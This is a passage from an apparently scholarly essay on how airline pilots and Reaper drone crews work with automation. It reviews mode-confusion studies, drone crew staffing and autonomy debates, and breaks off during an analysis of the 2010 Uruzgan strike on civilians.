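Earl Wiener of the University of Miami found similar gaps in the 1980s, when computerized airliners were new. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports his three-year field study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. In a "glass cockpit," computer screens replace many of the dials. Wiener surveyed volunteers in 1986 and again in 1987, and observed crews in flight. Among pilots with more than a year on the airplane, about 55 percent agreed that the automation still did things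 that surprised them, and about 20 percent agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand.

Most of these pilots liked the 757. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener reports high enthusiasm, but also reservations about safety. The automation could raise the workload as well as lower it, and pilots spent less time looking outside near airports, where other traffic is densest. Air traffic control often prevented crews from using the new features, especially managed climbs and descents, because a computed path is of little use if controllers keep interrupting it. Wiener's best-known summary of the study is that the most common questions in a glass cockpit are "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

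The finding on workload worried other airlines. The British airline Britannia interviewed 37 of its Boeing 767 pilots, all with at least a year on the airplane. Flight Safety Foundation (1992) reports that 32 of them admitted their workload had often been higher than on their old 737s when they first converted to the 767, though this doesn't show that it stayed higher.

In 1998, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed 757 and 767 pilots at another US airline for *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, using 15 of Wiener's 36 statements. They sent out 2,909 surveys and got 562 usable replies. The answers closely matched those of Wiener's pilots, although the typical respondent had more than twice as many hours on the airplane. Pilots rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that the automation still surprised them averaged 3.37, and the statement that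 they always knew which mode was active averaged 3.72. Pilots who agreed with one tended to disagree with the other.

Some pilots agreed both that the automation kept them ahead of the airplane and that they misunderstood some of its modes. Hutchins and colleagues connected this to the word "magic", which they had heard pilots use in interviews and in flight. Pilots with more hours in automated airplanes were less likely to see the automation that way. In Lee and See's terms, this kind of trust in the automation may be well placed on most days, but it isn't specific, because the pilot can't tell on which days it is misplaced.

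The survey also asked whether pilots always checked the mode display. The average answer was 3.61, which is probably too high, since everyone knew the right answer. Several pilots admitted that they didn't always check, and wrote in the margin that they knew they should. Four-fifths of the pilots didn't reply, so none of these averages can represent the whole airline.

### How a crew ends up in the wrong mode

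Sarter and Woods asked 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe their surprises in detail, because a survey can establish that pilots are surprised without showing why. Of the 887 pilots, 135 answered. The largest group of problems involved managed climbs and descents.

In one case, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller had them level off at 29,000, and they did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point on the map where the descent should have begun, the airplane stayed level. The autopilot, the autothrottle and the managed mode were all on, so everything looked right. The airspeed fell from 280 knots to 190 before the pilots worked out what was wrong. When they started the descent themselves, the computer sent the airplane down at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its path, which alerted air traffic control and raised the speed to the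 airplane's maximum.

Twenty-eight reports described modes that changed without a command from the pilot. Most concerned a safety feature. If a pilot selected a rate of climb or descent so extreme that the speed strayed too far from its target, the system dropped the selected rate and switched to a mode that protected the speed. The airplane might then climb or descend at a very different rate. The only notice was a changed abbreviation on the display, which a busy pilot could easily miss.

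A mode can also change because the pilot did something that usually has a different effect. Sarter and Woods describe an A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. As they reconstruct it, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the airplane was within 200 feet of the one selected earlier. Doing so at that moment, but not slightly earlier, put the airplane into a mode called open descent. The engines went to idle, and the autopilot held the speed by keeping the nose down, regardless of the altitude limits in the flight plan. The crew realized this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle. The claim that the pilot did not know about the change is an inference, but the crew's inaction is hard to explain otherwise.

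The A320 had another trap, which may have caused a crash near Strasbourg. Pilots could give the autopilot either a rate of descent, in feet per minute, or a path angle, in degrees. They used the same knob and display window for both, and a separate setting determined whether the number was a rate or an angle. Sarter and Woods point out that the two targets sound quite different but looked almost the same in the window.

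On January 20, 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg hit a mountain, and 87 of the 96 people aboard died. If the crew wanted a descent path of 3.3 degrees, they would have set "33" on the autopilot. At the airplane's speed of about 145 knots, that path would have brought it down at about 850 feet a minute. But if the autopilot was set for rate of descent, "33" meant 3,300 feet a minute, a slope of nearly 13 degrees.

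The investigators considered this confusion likely but not certain, because neither pilot survived to say which kind of descent they had meant to select. It would explain why the airplane came down far too steeply with no sign that the crew intended it. Airbus later changed the window to show descent rates with four digits.

Pilots in the MD-80 could catch a misplaced speed marker by comparing it with the posted card. At Strasbourg, if the explanation is right, the pilots had the number they wanted but it meant something different from what they intended, so a colleague who checked the digits would have found them correct.

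Hutchins's remedy was to make the difference between modes visible. He built a prototype display and installed it in a NASA simulator. A symbol's position showed whether the pilot or the computer had set the target, and whether the airplane's pitch was controlling its speed or its path. The symbol's color showed whether the mode was armed or engaged. Hutchins also suggested giving mode changes their own sounds. In the old Boeing 727, both pilots could hear a wheel spin whenever either of them adjusted the trim, but incidental cues like this had gradually disappeared from cockpits.

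### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods next built a simulator experiment around the problems that pilots had reported. They called the approach ethnographic because the problems came from real flying, but neither the survey nor the simulator study is ethnography in the sense used here. In the simulator study, the researchers wrote the scenario, including what would go wrong.

Twenty pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had airline experience on the 737-300, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse in non-routine situations.

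Before takeoff, for example, the researchers asked what the pilots would do if they had to stop at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the engines and brake. But below 64 knots the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Three of the 16 remembered this when asked directly. The other four pilots answered correctly at once, but one of them was following what seemed to be the standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

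During the approach to San Francisco, the researchers asked pilots how to leave the approach mode quickly, as a pilot might have to do to avoid another airplane. Three pilots knew all three ways, and seven knew none. When the radio signal that guides the descent failed, its indication disappeared from the display. Some pilots were looking at that display but still took several minutes to realize the signal had failed, though the researchers did not time this exactly. A disappearing symbol is a poor warning because people have to notice that something is missing.

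Experience helped pilots avoid some mistakes. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode that would use a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots.

These results are strong evidence that pilots who manage well every day can have serious gaps in what they know, but weaker evidence about how crews would perform. Some of the tests asked what a pilot would do instead of making the pilot do it. The instructor in the other seat was there to carry out instructions, whereas on an airline flight a second pilot might remember the autothrottle. The findings are also more than 30 years old and concern one airplane, so their percentages don't apply to pilots now. But the difficulty has not gone away, and *The “Good” Pilot* (Holder, 2025) lists training needs found in her research that include how to engage and disengage autoflight modes, how the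 modes depend on one another, and when to intervene.

### Routine flying

Holder gave this summary in July 2025. It drew on observations of flights in Boeing 737s, 767s and 777s and the A320, at airlines in Europe, Asia, Oceania and the Americas, and on simulator training and interviews. Modes are a fairly small part of it. The pilots Holder describes spend much of their effort managing interruptions and controlling the flow of information.

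This starts at the gate, during the turnaround, when crews calculate the kind of speeds that were wrong at Melbourne. Mechanics, fuelers, gate agents and cabin crew bring information when it's ready, even if the pilots may not want it then, and often come into the cockpit to deliver it. Holder timed one 21-minute stretch of a turnaround, from 17:23 to 17:44. The captain entered the new route while the first officer did the paperwork, filled out a card of takeoff and landing figures, and copied down the clearance. At 17:35, the gate agent brought the final load sheet, new weather and new dispatch data. Three minutes later, the captain was briefing the takeoff.

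Pilots cope with interruptions by putting the person interrupting on hold and afterward checking which step they completed last. They arrange their papers so that each one is within reach when they need it. In the air, they do tasks early while the workload is low, and if they fall behind, they ask the controller for a longer route or slow the airplane down. When something surprises them, they check the flight path first.

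Written procedures describe a tidier job than the one pilots do. Holder argues that pilots who depart from them are often showing professionalism, because they adapt the procedures to get a safe and efficient result. Like Suchman's argument about plans, this is persuasive, but Holder's summary has no figures for how often departures help and how often they do harm. Most flights end well whatever the crew did, so an observer can easily mistake a shortcut that merely did no harm for good judgment.

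Whether a skipped or altered step matters depends partly on what the step was for. A crew that pauses a checklist to deal with a fueler and then goes back to the last completed item still has the checklist's protection, but a pilot who stops checking the mode display has lost the protection that check provides, even if nothing goes wrong for years. Notes in the margins of the 1998 survey suggest that pilots understand this difference.

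Vegard Nergård's ethnography *Airmanship* (2026) looks more broadly at what makes a professional crew, drawing on more than 1,200 hours in the jumpseat and conversations with crews. Nergård treats safety as something that pilots and flight attendants create together through routines, judgment and shared standards. The fieldwork includes the cabin, which studies of autoflight usually ignore. It supports a view of pilots as people who interpret the weather, the airplane and their own condition, with the autopilot as one part of the job.

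### One autopilot, two pilots

When one pilot turns the autopilot on or off, the other pilot's work changes too. For *Safe work practice*, Wahl, Evjemo and Lind (2023) interviewed 15 Norwegian pilots from four airlines about this. If the pilot flying steers by hand, the pilot monitoring takes on more tasks and has to watch more closely. The pilots therefore chose how much automation to use based on what the two of them could handle together, given the weather, the route and how tired they were. One captain was not keen on having a colleague fly by hand at the end of a 14- or 15-hour day.

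Rank also matters. Some less experienced pilots were reluctant to fly by hand because they didn't want to inconvenience the captain, who might be expecting to relax a little once the autopilot was on. An airplane's design doesn't explain that reluctance, and an experiment that tested pilots one at a time would have missed it.

The pilots said the autopilot helped them work as a team because it gave them time to plan and talk. But both pilots could also lose track of what it was doing. One first officer remembered an approach on autopilot when the airplane seemed to break off the landing without a command, with no indication of why. The two pilots suddenly felt "several rows back in the aircraft", more like passengers. Others said that they double-checked less on familiar routes, and that they might forget to announce a mode change when their minds drifted.

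Other research supports what they say about drifting. Werfelman (2014) reports a study in which Stephen Casner of NASA and Jonathan Schooler of the University of California, Santa Barbara, found that when automation frees up time for pilots, they may not spend all of it thinking about the flight.

Wahl and colleagues relied on what pilots remembered and chose to tell them, and recommend watching crews on normal flights. Their interviews are still a useful correction to Sarter and Woods, who tested what each pilot knew about the system, because a pilot also needs to know what the other pilot knows and how much more work they can take on.

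### Flying by hand

Pilots have worried for decades that they will forget how to fly. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, American Airlines captain Warren Vanderburgh coined the phrase "children of the magenta" in 1997 for pilots who had grown too used to following the magenta course line on their screens. The airline was seeing more incidents in which crews became overloaded and lost track of the situation while looking down to work the computer. His warning was partly about skill and partly about judgment, since a pilot who can fly well may still keep typing when it would be better to take over.

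The pilots in the 1998 survey leaned toward agreeing that they might lose their flying skills (average 3.43), but their opinions varied more on this than on most other statements. Among the Norwegian pilots, one said that the "backbone-feeling" would weaken after two or three months of flying only on autopilot. A captain described a young first officer who broke off a landing in good weather, had trouble leveling off at 3,000 feet, struggled with the controls, and tried without success to engage the autopilot. In 2025, Holder listed proficiency and confidence in manual flying among the reported training needs, including what to do when the autopilot disconnects unexpectedly, as it did on Air France 447 in 2009.

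All of this evidence is testimony. It is consistent across decades and countries, which makes it hard to dismiss, but it doesn't measure how much skill pilots lose or how fast. Pilots may notice that flying feels less natural before they fly any worse, or they may get worse without noticing. To find out, researchers would have to test pilots flying by hand in a simulator and compare those who practice often with those who don't, or test the same pilots over time. The young first officer's trouble could also have come from inexperience rather than lost skill.

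The argument for automation is that it has made flying safer overall, by enough to justify some loss of skill. Wahl and colleagues call automation a major contributor to safety, without giving figures. Airline accidents have become much rarer since the first glass cockpits, which rules out the idea that automation has made flying more dangerous on balance. But engines, collision warnings, weather forecasts and crew training improved over the same decades, so the accident record alone can't show how much of the gain came from autoflight.

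A first officer in the Norwegian study said that pilots are more likely to spoil an approach by hand than on autopilot, "particularly for us that fly so little" manually. That is a good reason to leave the autopilot on for any given flight, but a pilot who always does so will be less prepared when it fails. The crews' answer was to practice flying by hand when the weather was good and both pilots were rested. Airlines differ in how much manual flying they allow, and because junior pilots hesitate to ask, their chance to practice often depends on the captain. Many of the captains said they encouraged their first officers to turn the autopilot off.

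## Reaper drone crews at work

Timothy Cullen's *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft* (2011) describes the work of Air Force drone crews and how it had changed. The first crews of the Predator, which the Air Force tried out over the Balkans in the 1990s, spent most of their time programming the autopilot and passing on pictures. By 2010, crews of the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, were questioning intelligence analysts, advising commanders on the ground and firing missiles.

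Cullen, an Air Force fighter pilot, wrote the thesis at MIT under the historian of technology David Mindell. In 2009 and 2010, Cullen interviewed 50 pilots, 26 sensor operators, 13 mission intelligence coordinators and 8 imagery analysts, and watched training missions at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. Cullen draws on Hutchins and Suchman, and follows the information crews use to find and kill people as it moves from person to person and screen to screen, as Hutchins did with landing speeds.

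Few outsiders could have done Cullen's fieldwork. Elish, who also studied Air Force drone operations, could not observe training or read the manuals. An Air Force commander explained that the manuals were "official" documents and that the contractors who wrote the courses wouldn't want competitors to see them. Cullen did get access, but the public version of the thesis is heavily redacted. The geographer Derek Gregory reproduced page 94 as an example in *Predatory networks*, a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations, and noted the irony that Cullen complains in the thesis about how little the public knows of drone crews' work. The redactions hide the name of at least one influential commander. Where a whole passage is missing, readers can't tell whether it covered tactics, equipment or someone's mistake.

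Cullen watched training, so the thesis's account of combat depends largely on what people told him. He lists interviews with people who worked with the aircraft or its pictures, but not with the soldiers they supported. Elish also suspects that Cullen's wish to win respect for drone crews may have limited the analysis.

### Inside the ground control station

The pilot and the sensor operator sit side by side in a dark, cold room, in front of at least six screens. Elish, who saw stations used for training, describes beige plastic, tangled cords and what looked like old Windows software. The screens show the aircraft's speed and altitude, video from its cameras, maps, and secure chat rooms. One pilot told Elish that the station looked as if someone "just kept adding another screen because it seemed like a good idea". Another, who had flown fighters, said that getting into an F-22 felt like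 putting on a second skin, while the drone station felt like the "worst designed system in history".

A third crew member, the mission intelligence coordinator, joins them in the station, as Clausen describes in the Air Force article *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*. The coordinator handles much of the communication with the intelligence staff outside.

A separate crew near the war zone handles takeoff and landing because of the satellite delay. *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* (2021), a brief from the Washington policy institute CSIS, reports that the satellite is 22,000 miles up and that a signal takes about 270 milliseconds to travel through it to the aircraft. A pilot who moves the stick therefore sees the result more than half a second later, which is tolerable at altitude but dangerous just above a runway.

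The aircraft can stay up for 16 hours or more, so crews change mid-flight. Aviation Today (2017) follows a Predator pilot through a normal shift. The pilot arrives up to an hour early for a briefing on the weather and any changes since the day before. Intelligence staff then brief each crew on its mission, and somebody asks the crew members how much they have slept and how stressed they are. In the station, the outgoing crew gives a last briefing. The crews then swap one seat at a time, the sensor operator first and then the pilot, so for a few minutes a newcomer works next to somebody who knows what has been happening.

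### Working out what is on the screen

Cullen found that even on scripted training missions, Reaper crews routinely looked at an object on their display and asked, "What is that?" They had to tell fighters and threats from civilians going about their day, and often could not do so from the video alone. The crews called this work "building a picture of what was going on", and it required information they could not get from the aircraft or anyone inside the station.

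Suppose the camera shows a truck stopped beside a road at night and two people digging next to it. The sensor operator can zoom in or switch to infrared, but may still see only warm shapes. The pilot can radio nearby troops to ask whether they know of anyone working there. The coordinator can ask intelligence analysts watching the same video at another base. According to Smithsonian Magazine, such analysts use a classified chat room to discuss what they see, and they type a summary onto the images. They also talk to the sensor operator, the air operations center in charge of the mission, and the people who asked for the information. The crew will interpret the next hour of video differently if the troops reply that a farmer is repairing a ditch than if they reply that a bomb went off there last week.

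Cullen says crews negotiate these answers with ground commanders, analysts and others across the Middle East and the United States. Elish interprets this as consensus building, which depends on rank and organization as well as eyesight. Cullen also borrows a phrase from Hutchins's work on ship navigation to describe people as the "malleable and adjustable coordinating tissue" of a system, who connect equipment that the designers left separate.

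The task is harder in one respect than setting the speed markers in an MD-80, because a Reaper crew has no printed card to check against. If an analyst in Virginia and a sensor operator in Nevada agree that the blurred shape a man is carrying is a rifle, their agreement is not an independent check, because both have been looking at the same video. The Emirates crew had the same problem when they compared two copies of the same speeds. A soldier who can see the man from a nearby hill provides independent evidence. Members of a group can also convince each other of something false, as happened before the 2010 strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan.

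### From passing on pictures to giving advice

None of this conversation was possible in the original design. According to Gregory's summary of the thesis, a Predator mission over Bosnia began when an air operations center in Vicenza, Italy, sent a list of 50 to 300 things to photograph to a planning cell in a tent beside the ground control station. The planners turned the list into a detailed set of targets. The pilot programmed the autopilot to fly from one target to the next and monitored the flight path, while two sensor operators found each target and kept the camera on it.

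The station was experimental, and security rules barred it from sending or receiving classified information, so crew and planners talked through the tent flaps or by telephone. The video ran by cable to the tent, where the planners encrypted it and sent it to commanders and to 10 or 12 analysts in the United States. The analysts got a poorer picture than people in the region did, and they posted clips and labeled stills on a classified web page. At first a commander might wait 72 hours for a requested image. The wait fell to 48 hours, and commanders could later change the targets during a flight, but the crew, whom Cullen calls "a passive source of data", still had very little say.

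The manufacturer, General Atomics, had also designed the station to stand alone, with no two-way communication between the crew and others on the mission. Cullen credits the crews and their commanders with changing this. In 2002 and 2003, pilots and sensor operators returned from a period with the CIA and argued that the Air Force should fly most of each mission from Nevada, where they could use secure networks and databases that were hard to reach from a bare airfield in Kuwait or Pakistan. The Air Force began doing so in 2003, and a single intelligence coordinator inside the station replaced the tent. Crews in Nevada knew more about the war than they had when they were based near it.

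The new connections also depended on people using them. One commander, whose name is redacted, regularly kept in touch with troops by two-way voice and text chat, and built relationships with particular commanders in Afghanistan. Cullen writes that crews were not satisfied with simple connections to other people and "demanded interactive dialog". By late 2009, this kind of contact was ordinary. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Indispensable Weapon*, which covers that period, an interviewee describes spending "hours and hours" talking with the units on the ground, and says that crews could recommend a different action if they thought it would work better.

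Cullen's interviewees were mostly crew members, who had reason to remember their own initiative. Demand from the wars must have mattered too. The same magazine article counts five continuous drone patrols in 2004 and 39 in December 2009, and an Air Force that wanted so many more patrols had good reason to pay for better links. But money and satellites don't explain why the crews used the links to ask questions and offer advice, rather than just to send the same pictures faster. Cullen's explanation for that is convincing.

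### Weapons and a new vocabulary

The first known killing by a drone took place in 2001. Cullen argues that the Predator's pilots became "decision makers" once it carried missiles. A crew could now affect events on the battlefield, watch the result and adjust. A fighter or bomber pilot usually drops a bomb and flies away, whereas a drone crew keeps the aircraft overhead and assesses the damage, including what happened to the people below.

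The term "decision makers" needs some qualification because a crew doesn't choose targets alone. Elish notes that military lawyers help assess the target before an Air Force drone releases a bomb, and commanders outside the station have their own authority. But because the aircraft carried weapons, others had a reason to bring the crew into the discussion, and the crew had a reason to insist on understanding what they were looking at.

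One Reaper squadron, the 42nd Attack Squadron, even changed its vocabulary. Its sensor operators stopped "operating a sensor ball" and began to "fly a targeting pod", as a fighter crew would. The mission intelligence coordinator became an "intelligence crewmember". Surveillance missions became "non-traditional" intelligence missions, the term that fighter and bomber crews used. Cullen thinks the squadron did this to influence how its members saw themselves and to make them more assertive during missions. It also raised their standing in a service that admires fighter pilots. The Air Force as a whole was moving in the same direction, and in March 2010 it was changing drone crews' training, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force works to instill ‘warrior culture’ in drone crews*.

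An assertive crew is useful if its members speak up when they doubt the man on the screen is a fighter, but the same confidence can lead them to press for a strike. Cullen's material shows why the Air Force wanted crews to take part in decisions, though it can't establish how often they used their influence to prevent a strike or to encourage one.

### Remote presence

Cullen found that Reaper crews learned to feel as if they were at the scene, and called the feeling "remote presence". It was especially strong in sensor operators, who spoke of "becoming the camera" and felt "transported" to a point above the battlefield.

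The sharp picture only partly explains the feeling. As Elish reads the thesis, the connection with fellow service members also did much to create it. A crew that has talked with a platoon for hours and can hear the strain in a soldier's voice has good reason to feel involved. In sUAS News' *Americas Military* (2013), a sensor operator named Will says that his best friend from childhood was an Army captain in Afghanistan, and that he "would be on edge all day" if something happened to his friend.

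This also makes the presence lopsided. Gregory has argued that voice and chat with American troops encourage crews to see the ground as those troops see it. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou points out that the people on the screen can't look back. A crew may feel very close to a platoon and know almost nothing about the family in the next compound. The interviews are good evidence that crews feel present, and they count against the idea that distance always makes crews indifferent. But a crew can feel vividly present without understanding what is happening on the ground.

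For a pilot, the camera's point of view can even be a hazard. ASASI's *HF of RPAS* (2021), a set of slides from a society of air safety investigators, collects incidents that remote pilots described. One pilot used the movable camera during landing to check that the aircraft was clear to turn. Sometimes the sensor operator swung the camera, which made the aircraft seem to turn when it was flying straight, and the pilot had to concentrate on not reacting. In an airliner, the pilot's sense of motion would help to correct that impression, but a remote pilot in Nevada can't feel the aircraft move.

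### What crews trusted

Cullen names trust in automation as one of the things that shaped these crews. The openly available text has more about what they distrusted than what they trusted. The early Predator pilots relied on the autopilot, but their job left them little choice, so their reliance is poor evidence of trust.

Crews found the ground control station "finicky" and prone to failure. Early Predators often crashed because the displays did not show that the aircraft was becoming unstable in time for the crew to correct it. General Atomics had not given the early crews the manuals that pilots normally learn from, so the crews worked out techniques by trial and error and taught them to newcomers in person. This was inefficient, and a crew's confidence in the equipment came to depend on who had trained them.

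According to the ASASI slides, a source outside the thesis, pilots have to keep updating the preprogrammed route that a drone flies when it loses its satellite link, because an old plan can produce an "automation surprise". If a crew forgets to update the route for two hours, the aircraft will still fly it as programmed, even though the situation has changed. Another pilot in the slides recovered an aircraft thanks to "muscle memory" for the button that disengages its stability augmentation system (SAS). The pilot had practiced this until it was automatic, and so presumably didn't expect the system to work every time.

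Ground equipment can also mislead a crew who do everything else right. In November 2015, a Reaper's starter-generator failed and its crew diverted it to a different launch and recovery team. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this team tried to take control without calibrating their station for a Reaper. The aircraft went into reverse thrust, stalled, lost altitude and crashed. The controls apparently had a different effect from the one the team intended, as may have happened with the "33" at Strasbourg.

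### How many people an "unmanned" aircraft needs

The Air Force's unit of drone work is the combat air patrol, which uses four aircraft to keep one over an area around the clock. Elish cites Air Force officer Michael Kreuzer's count of 210 people for one Predator or Reaper patrol, with 61 near the war zone and 149 in the United States. Mindell puts the number at more than 150 in *War Robots Don't Have Minds of Their Own* (2015), an excerpt from his book *Our Robots, Ourselves*.

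The two figures don't contradict each other, since 210 is more than 150, but they probably count different jobs. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24 hours* (2015) lists American staff by occupation. Adding up its entries gives 54 people in mission control and 95 who process the intelligence, which together make Kreuzer's 149. The CSIS brief leaves out the people who process intelligence altogether:

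| Where people work | Count that Elish cites | CSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and recovery, near the war zone | 61 | 59 |
| Mission control, in the United States | 54 | 49 |
| Processing the intelligence | 95 | Not counted |
| Total | 210 | 108 |

Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether to count the analysts who study the video in a drone's total. Mindell doesn't break down his figure, which may leave out some of the analysts or date from an earlier year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives another total, about 170.

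CSIS has a good argument for leaving analysts out of its count, which still comes to 108 people for one aircraft in the air. The analysts' work comes from the decision to watch a place all day, and a crewed airplane carrying the same cameras for the same number of hours would produce just as much video to study. General Atomics helped pay for the brief and has an interest in a low count, but the argument is sound regardless.

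CSIS estimates that a continuous patrol needs thirteen pilots and thirteen sensor operators, who make up ten crews in mission control and three for launch and recovery. If every post were filled, each mission control crew would spend about 17 of the week's 168 hours at the controls. The remaining hours have to cover briefings, training, leave and sleep. But in September 2019, 20 percent of the Air Force's drone pilot positions and 28 percent of its sensor operator positions were vacant.

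CSIS found that staffing per aircraft was similar for drones and crewed aircraft, but the Reaper flew far more. At its peak, each Reaper flew nearly 1,500 hours a year, compared with 400 to 800 for most crewed surveillance planes. The Air Force got more flying out of each person, but commanders used all of it, so the total number of people didn't fall.

### Mindell on autonomy

Mindell uses the Predator as evidence in a broader argument about robots. Hathaway, in a review of *Our Robots, Ourselves*, quotes the three ideas that Mindell calls myths. The first is linear progress, the belief that machines go from direct human control to remote control and then to full autonomy. The second is replacement, the belief that machines take over human jobs one for one, although they usually change the job and often add to it. The third is full autonomy. Mindell would rather ask where the people are,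 who they are, what they are doing and when.

Cullen's history fits Mindell's argument about linear progress very well. The Predator's first crews programmed waypoints and watched, which made it a fairly autonomous aircraft on the usual scale. Ten years later, its crews intervened constantly, and the Air Force considered it far more valuable. The history is weaker as independent support, because Mindell supervised Cullen's thesis and they both rely on the same aircraft. Mindell also has other cases, from undersea exploration to airliners, and told Robohub that the argument rests on "40 years' worth of examples".

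According to CSIS, the US Army flew its own version of the Predator, the Gray Eagle, with point-and-click controls and automatic takeoff and landing, while the Air Force was still using a stick and throttle and landing by hand. The Army also let enlisted soldiers fly it, but the Air Force required officers. Since the technology was available to both services, much of the difference evidently came from how each saw the pilot's role.

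Since Mindell's book, Air Force drones have moved in the direction that the linear story predicts. *What's it Like to Fly an MQ-9?* (Hilborn, 2025), a short Air Force video, still features a Reaper pilot and a sensor operator, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a single crew of two has controlled three Reapers at once. The Air Force's new uncrewed combat aircraft, whose prototypes first flew in 2025, go further, because software flies them and a person assigns the task. The Predator's history does not prove that this trend will reverse.

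CSIS estimates that automatic takeoff, landing and taxiing could remove the three pilots and three sensor operators from the launch and recovery team. If one crew could also manage three aircraft all day, the number of pilots and sensor operators in mission control would fall from 20 to about seven per patrol. Together these changes would reduce the staff of 108 by around 19. More than half of the 108 are maintainers, who would still have to fix the aircraft. CSIS also mentions studies of using artificial intelligence to take over part of the work of the 95 people who process intelligence. If that succeeds, it could reduce staffing more than automating the flying would.

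In a review for *Nature*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg summarizes Mindell's case against full autonomy as the point that a machine may run by itself for a while, but people's intentions and assumptions are built into it. This argument does not depend on head counts. It is true of any machine that people design, including one that picks its own targets, so no new aircraft could refute it. For the same reason, it can't be used to judge whether a particular aircraft is safe to leave alone.

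Mindell's question about when people do their work is more useful here. As an aircraft becomes more autonomous, people make more decisions beforehand, in an office or a laboratory. The Reaper crews in Cullen's thesis could pause when they saw a shape they didn't recognize and ask the troops below what it was. An engineer who decides months earlier how software should classify such shapes has more time to think and test, but cannot ask the troops about a particular shape.

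## The 2010 drone strike in Uruzgan

Asking troops on the ground helps a drone crew less if the troops have already made up their minds. On February 21, 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through the mountains of central Afghanistan for more than three and a half hours. The crew was in radio contact with American soldiers, who took the vehicles for a Taliban convoy. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians, including shopkeepers going to buy stock, students, and people with medical appointments. Most were Hazaras, a people the Taliban had persecuted, and they were traveling together for safety. Two Army helicopters fired on the vehicles at 8:46 a.m.

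Elish analyzes the strike but did not observe any part of it. The evidence is the military's own investigation file, more than 2,000 pages of interviews, messages and transcripts. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011), in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, published the radio calls and cockpit conversations after a freedom of information request. Alexander Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, points out that this transcript includes everything the Predator crew said, even to one another, but includes other people only when they spoke to the crew by radio. (This is not the Barbara Holder who studied airline pilots.)

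In *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the first part of an essay published on Geographical Imaginations, Derek Gregory argues that critics who rely on the transcript have focused too much on the crew. Gregory's reconstruction also uses the interviews, which fill many gaps. But the witnesses gave those interviews after learning who had died, and they had reason to defend themselves.

### Who could see what

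A Special Forces team of 12 and 50 Afghan soldiers and police had landed near the village of Khod at about 3 a.m. to search for a bomb factory. They had to wait until 6:15 to begin. While they waited, they picked up Taliban radio calls for fighters to gather and attack. Shortly before 5, the crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles five or six kilometers to the north.

The team's captain was the ground commander and could order a strike in self-defense. An Air Force sergeant, the air controller, spoke to the aircraft on the captain's behalf. The later parts of Gregory's essay, *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) and *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, show how widely the other participants were spread and how much their information differed:

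| People | Where | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Captain and air controller | Khod | Radio reports from aircraft, intercepted Taliban calls |
| Predator crew | Nevada | Drone video, radio to the air controller, text chat |
| Screeners, who analyzed the video | Florida | The same video, text chat with Nevada and Kandahar, no link to the air controller |
| Special operations command post | Kandahar | The same video, text chat, the captain's reports |
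| Its headquarters | Bagram | The same video, radio traffic |
| Helicopter crews | In the air or at nearby bases | Radio, no drone video |

People in four places could watch the vehicles, but the captain had to decide from other people's descriptions.

### A decision before the evidence

When the gunship's crew reported the vehicles, the air controller immediately answered that they were "bad" and that the team would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". The gunship's sensors showed only warm shapes, so its commander asked for the Predator's better camera. Three minutes after the Predator crew found the first vehicle, the controller radioed that the team needed to destroy all the vehicles and everyone with them.

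The crew had therefore joined others who were already looking for a justification to strike. The pilot's first report described "definite tactical movement", repeating a term the controller had just used. The controller knew that the rules of engagement made tactical maneuvering one of the grounds for a pre-emptive strike. Asked about it later, the pilot said the people weren't moving in the random way one would expect of "normal civilians".

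The crew took up the search eagerly. In a passage Elish quotes, someone asks about the plan and the pilot answers, "hope we get to shoot the truck with all the dudes in it". When the crew couldn't see weapons, the pilot suggested that the men had wrapped them in their clothes. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. Investigators later asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the strike, and he or she replied that it could have "travelled north".

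The investigators, led by Army Major General Timothy McHale, went through the transcript with the crew's squadron commander. They identified 19 passages in which the crew seemed predisposed to confirm a target and 13 in which it modified the screeners' assessments. The commander replied that the controller had leaned toward a strike before the crew did, and that the crew had not expressed its own eagerness over the radio.

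The first point is right, but the second is hard to accept. At 5:40 the screeners reported a man helping a child into one of the vehicles. The crew thought they saw a scuffle in another vehicle, and the pilot, without consulting the screeners, told the controller this was "potential use of human shields".

### From "child" to "early teens"

The screeners had first reported a child at 5:36. The sensor operator swore and doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles, and asked why they hadn't said "possible child". At 5:38 the screeners reported two children, and the pilot told the controller there were "two possible children".

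The pilot later explained that the crew added "possible" when it wasn't sure. A sergeant at Bagram said that all such calls had been only "possible" before the strike. But the word doesn't appear in any of the screeners' messages about children that the sergeant read to the investigators.

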